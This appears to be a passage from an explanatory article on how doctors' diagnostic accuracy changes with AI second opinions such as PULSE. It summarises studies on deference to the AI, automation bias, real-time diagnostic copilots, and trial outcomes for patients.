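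Five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's. They corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their mistakes but gave up some correct answers, and their final accuracy was 48 to 56 per cent. PULSE was wrong in 35 cases, and none of the five got more than three of those right in their final diagnoses. So nearly all of their gain came from adopting the answers of PULSE, which was more accurate than they were.

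Six other doctors saw PULSE's output while they were still working on the cases. Their accuracy was similar, at 45 to 62 per cent, but they agreed with PULSE less often. They were right and PULSE was wrong in 4 to 17 per cent of all cases, and the reverse was true in 7 to 24 per cent. The most accurate of them solved 51 cases, four more than PULSE. Making different errors from PULSE may have helped that doctor do better, but a difference this small could be chance.

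The evidence conflicts on whether doctors defer more to AI advice when they see it before or after making their own diagnosis. In Huang and colleagues' study, doctors followed PULSE more closely when its advice came after their own diagnosis. But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

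Deferring to an adviser who is wrong does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with training in AI. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent.

Doctors also have to recognise when their own answer is better. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article on 106 experiments that paired people with AI. Pairing helped when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and hurt when the AI was more accurate. A more accurate second opinion can therefore improve a doctor's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the second opinion alone.

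*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice during simulated appointments. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI and 65 per cent without it. The advice improved accuracy, but this comparison cannot show whether it did so because the AI was better at diagnosis than the doctors or because it made different errors from theirs.

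### Better decisions and patients' health

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, in which a language model read clinicians' notes as they typed and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians received this second opinion without having to suspect a mistake first, so it did not depend on someone with a flawed world model deciding whether to ask.

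Epocrates describes a trial of AI assistance that included 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the AI rated the diagnoses as more appropriate and the treatment plans as better in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent in the other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

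The reviewers may have valued changes that made no difference to patients, or the trial may have missed a small benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point, a quarter of the failure rate. Most patients recovered within two weeks with or without the AI, so even good corrections could prevent few treatment failures.
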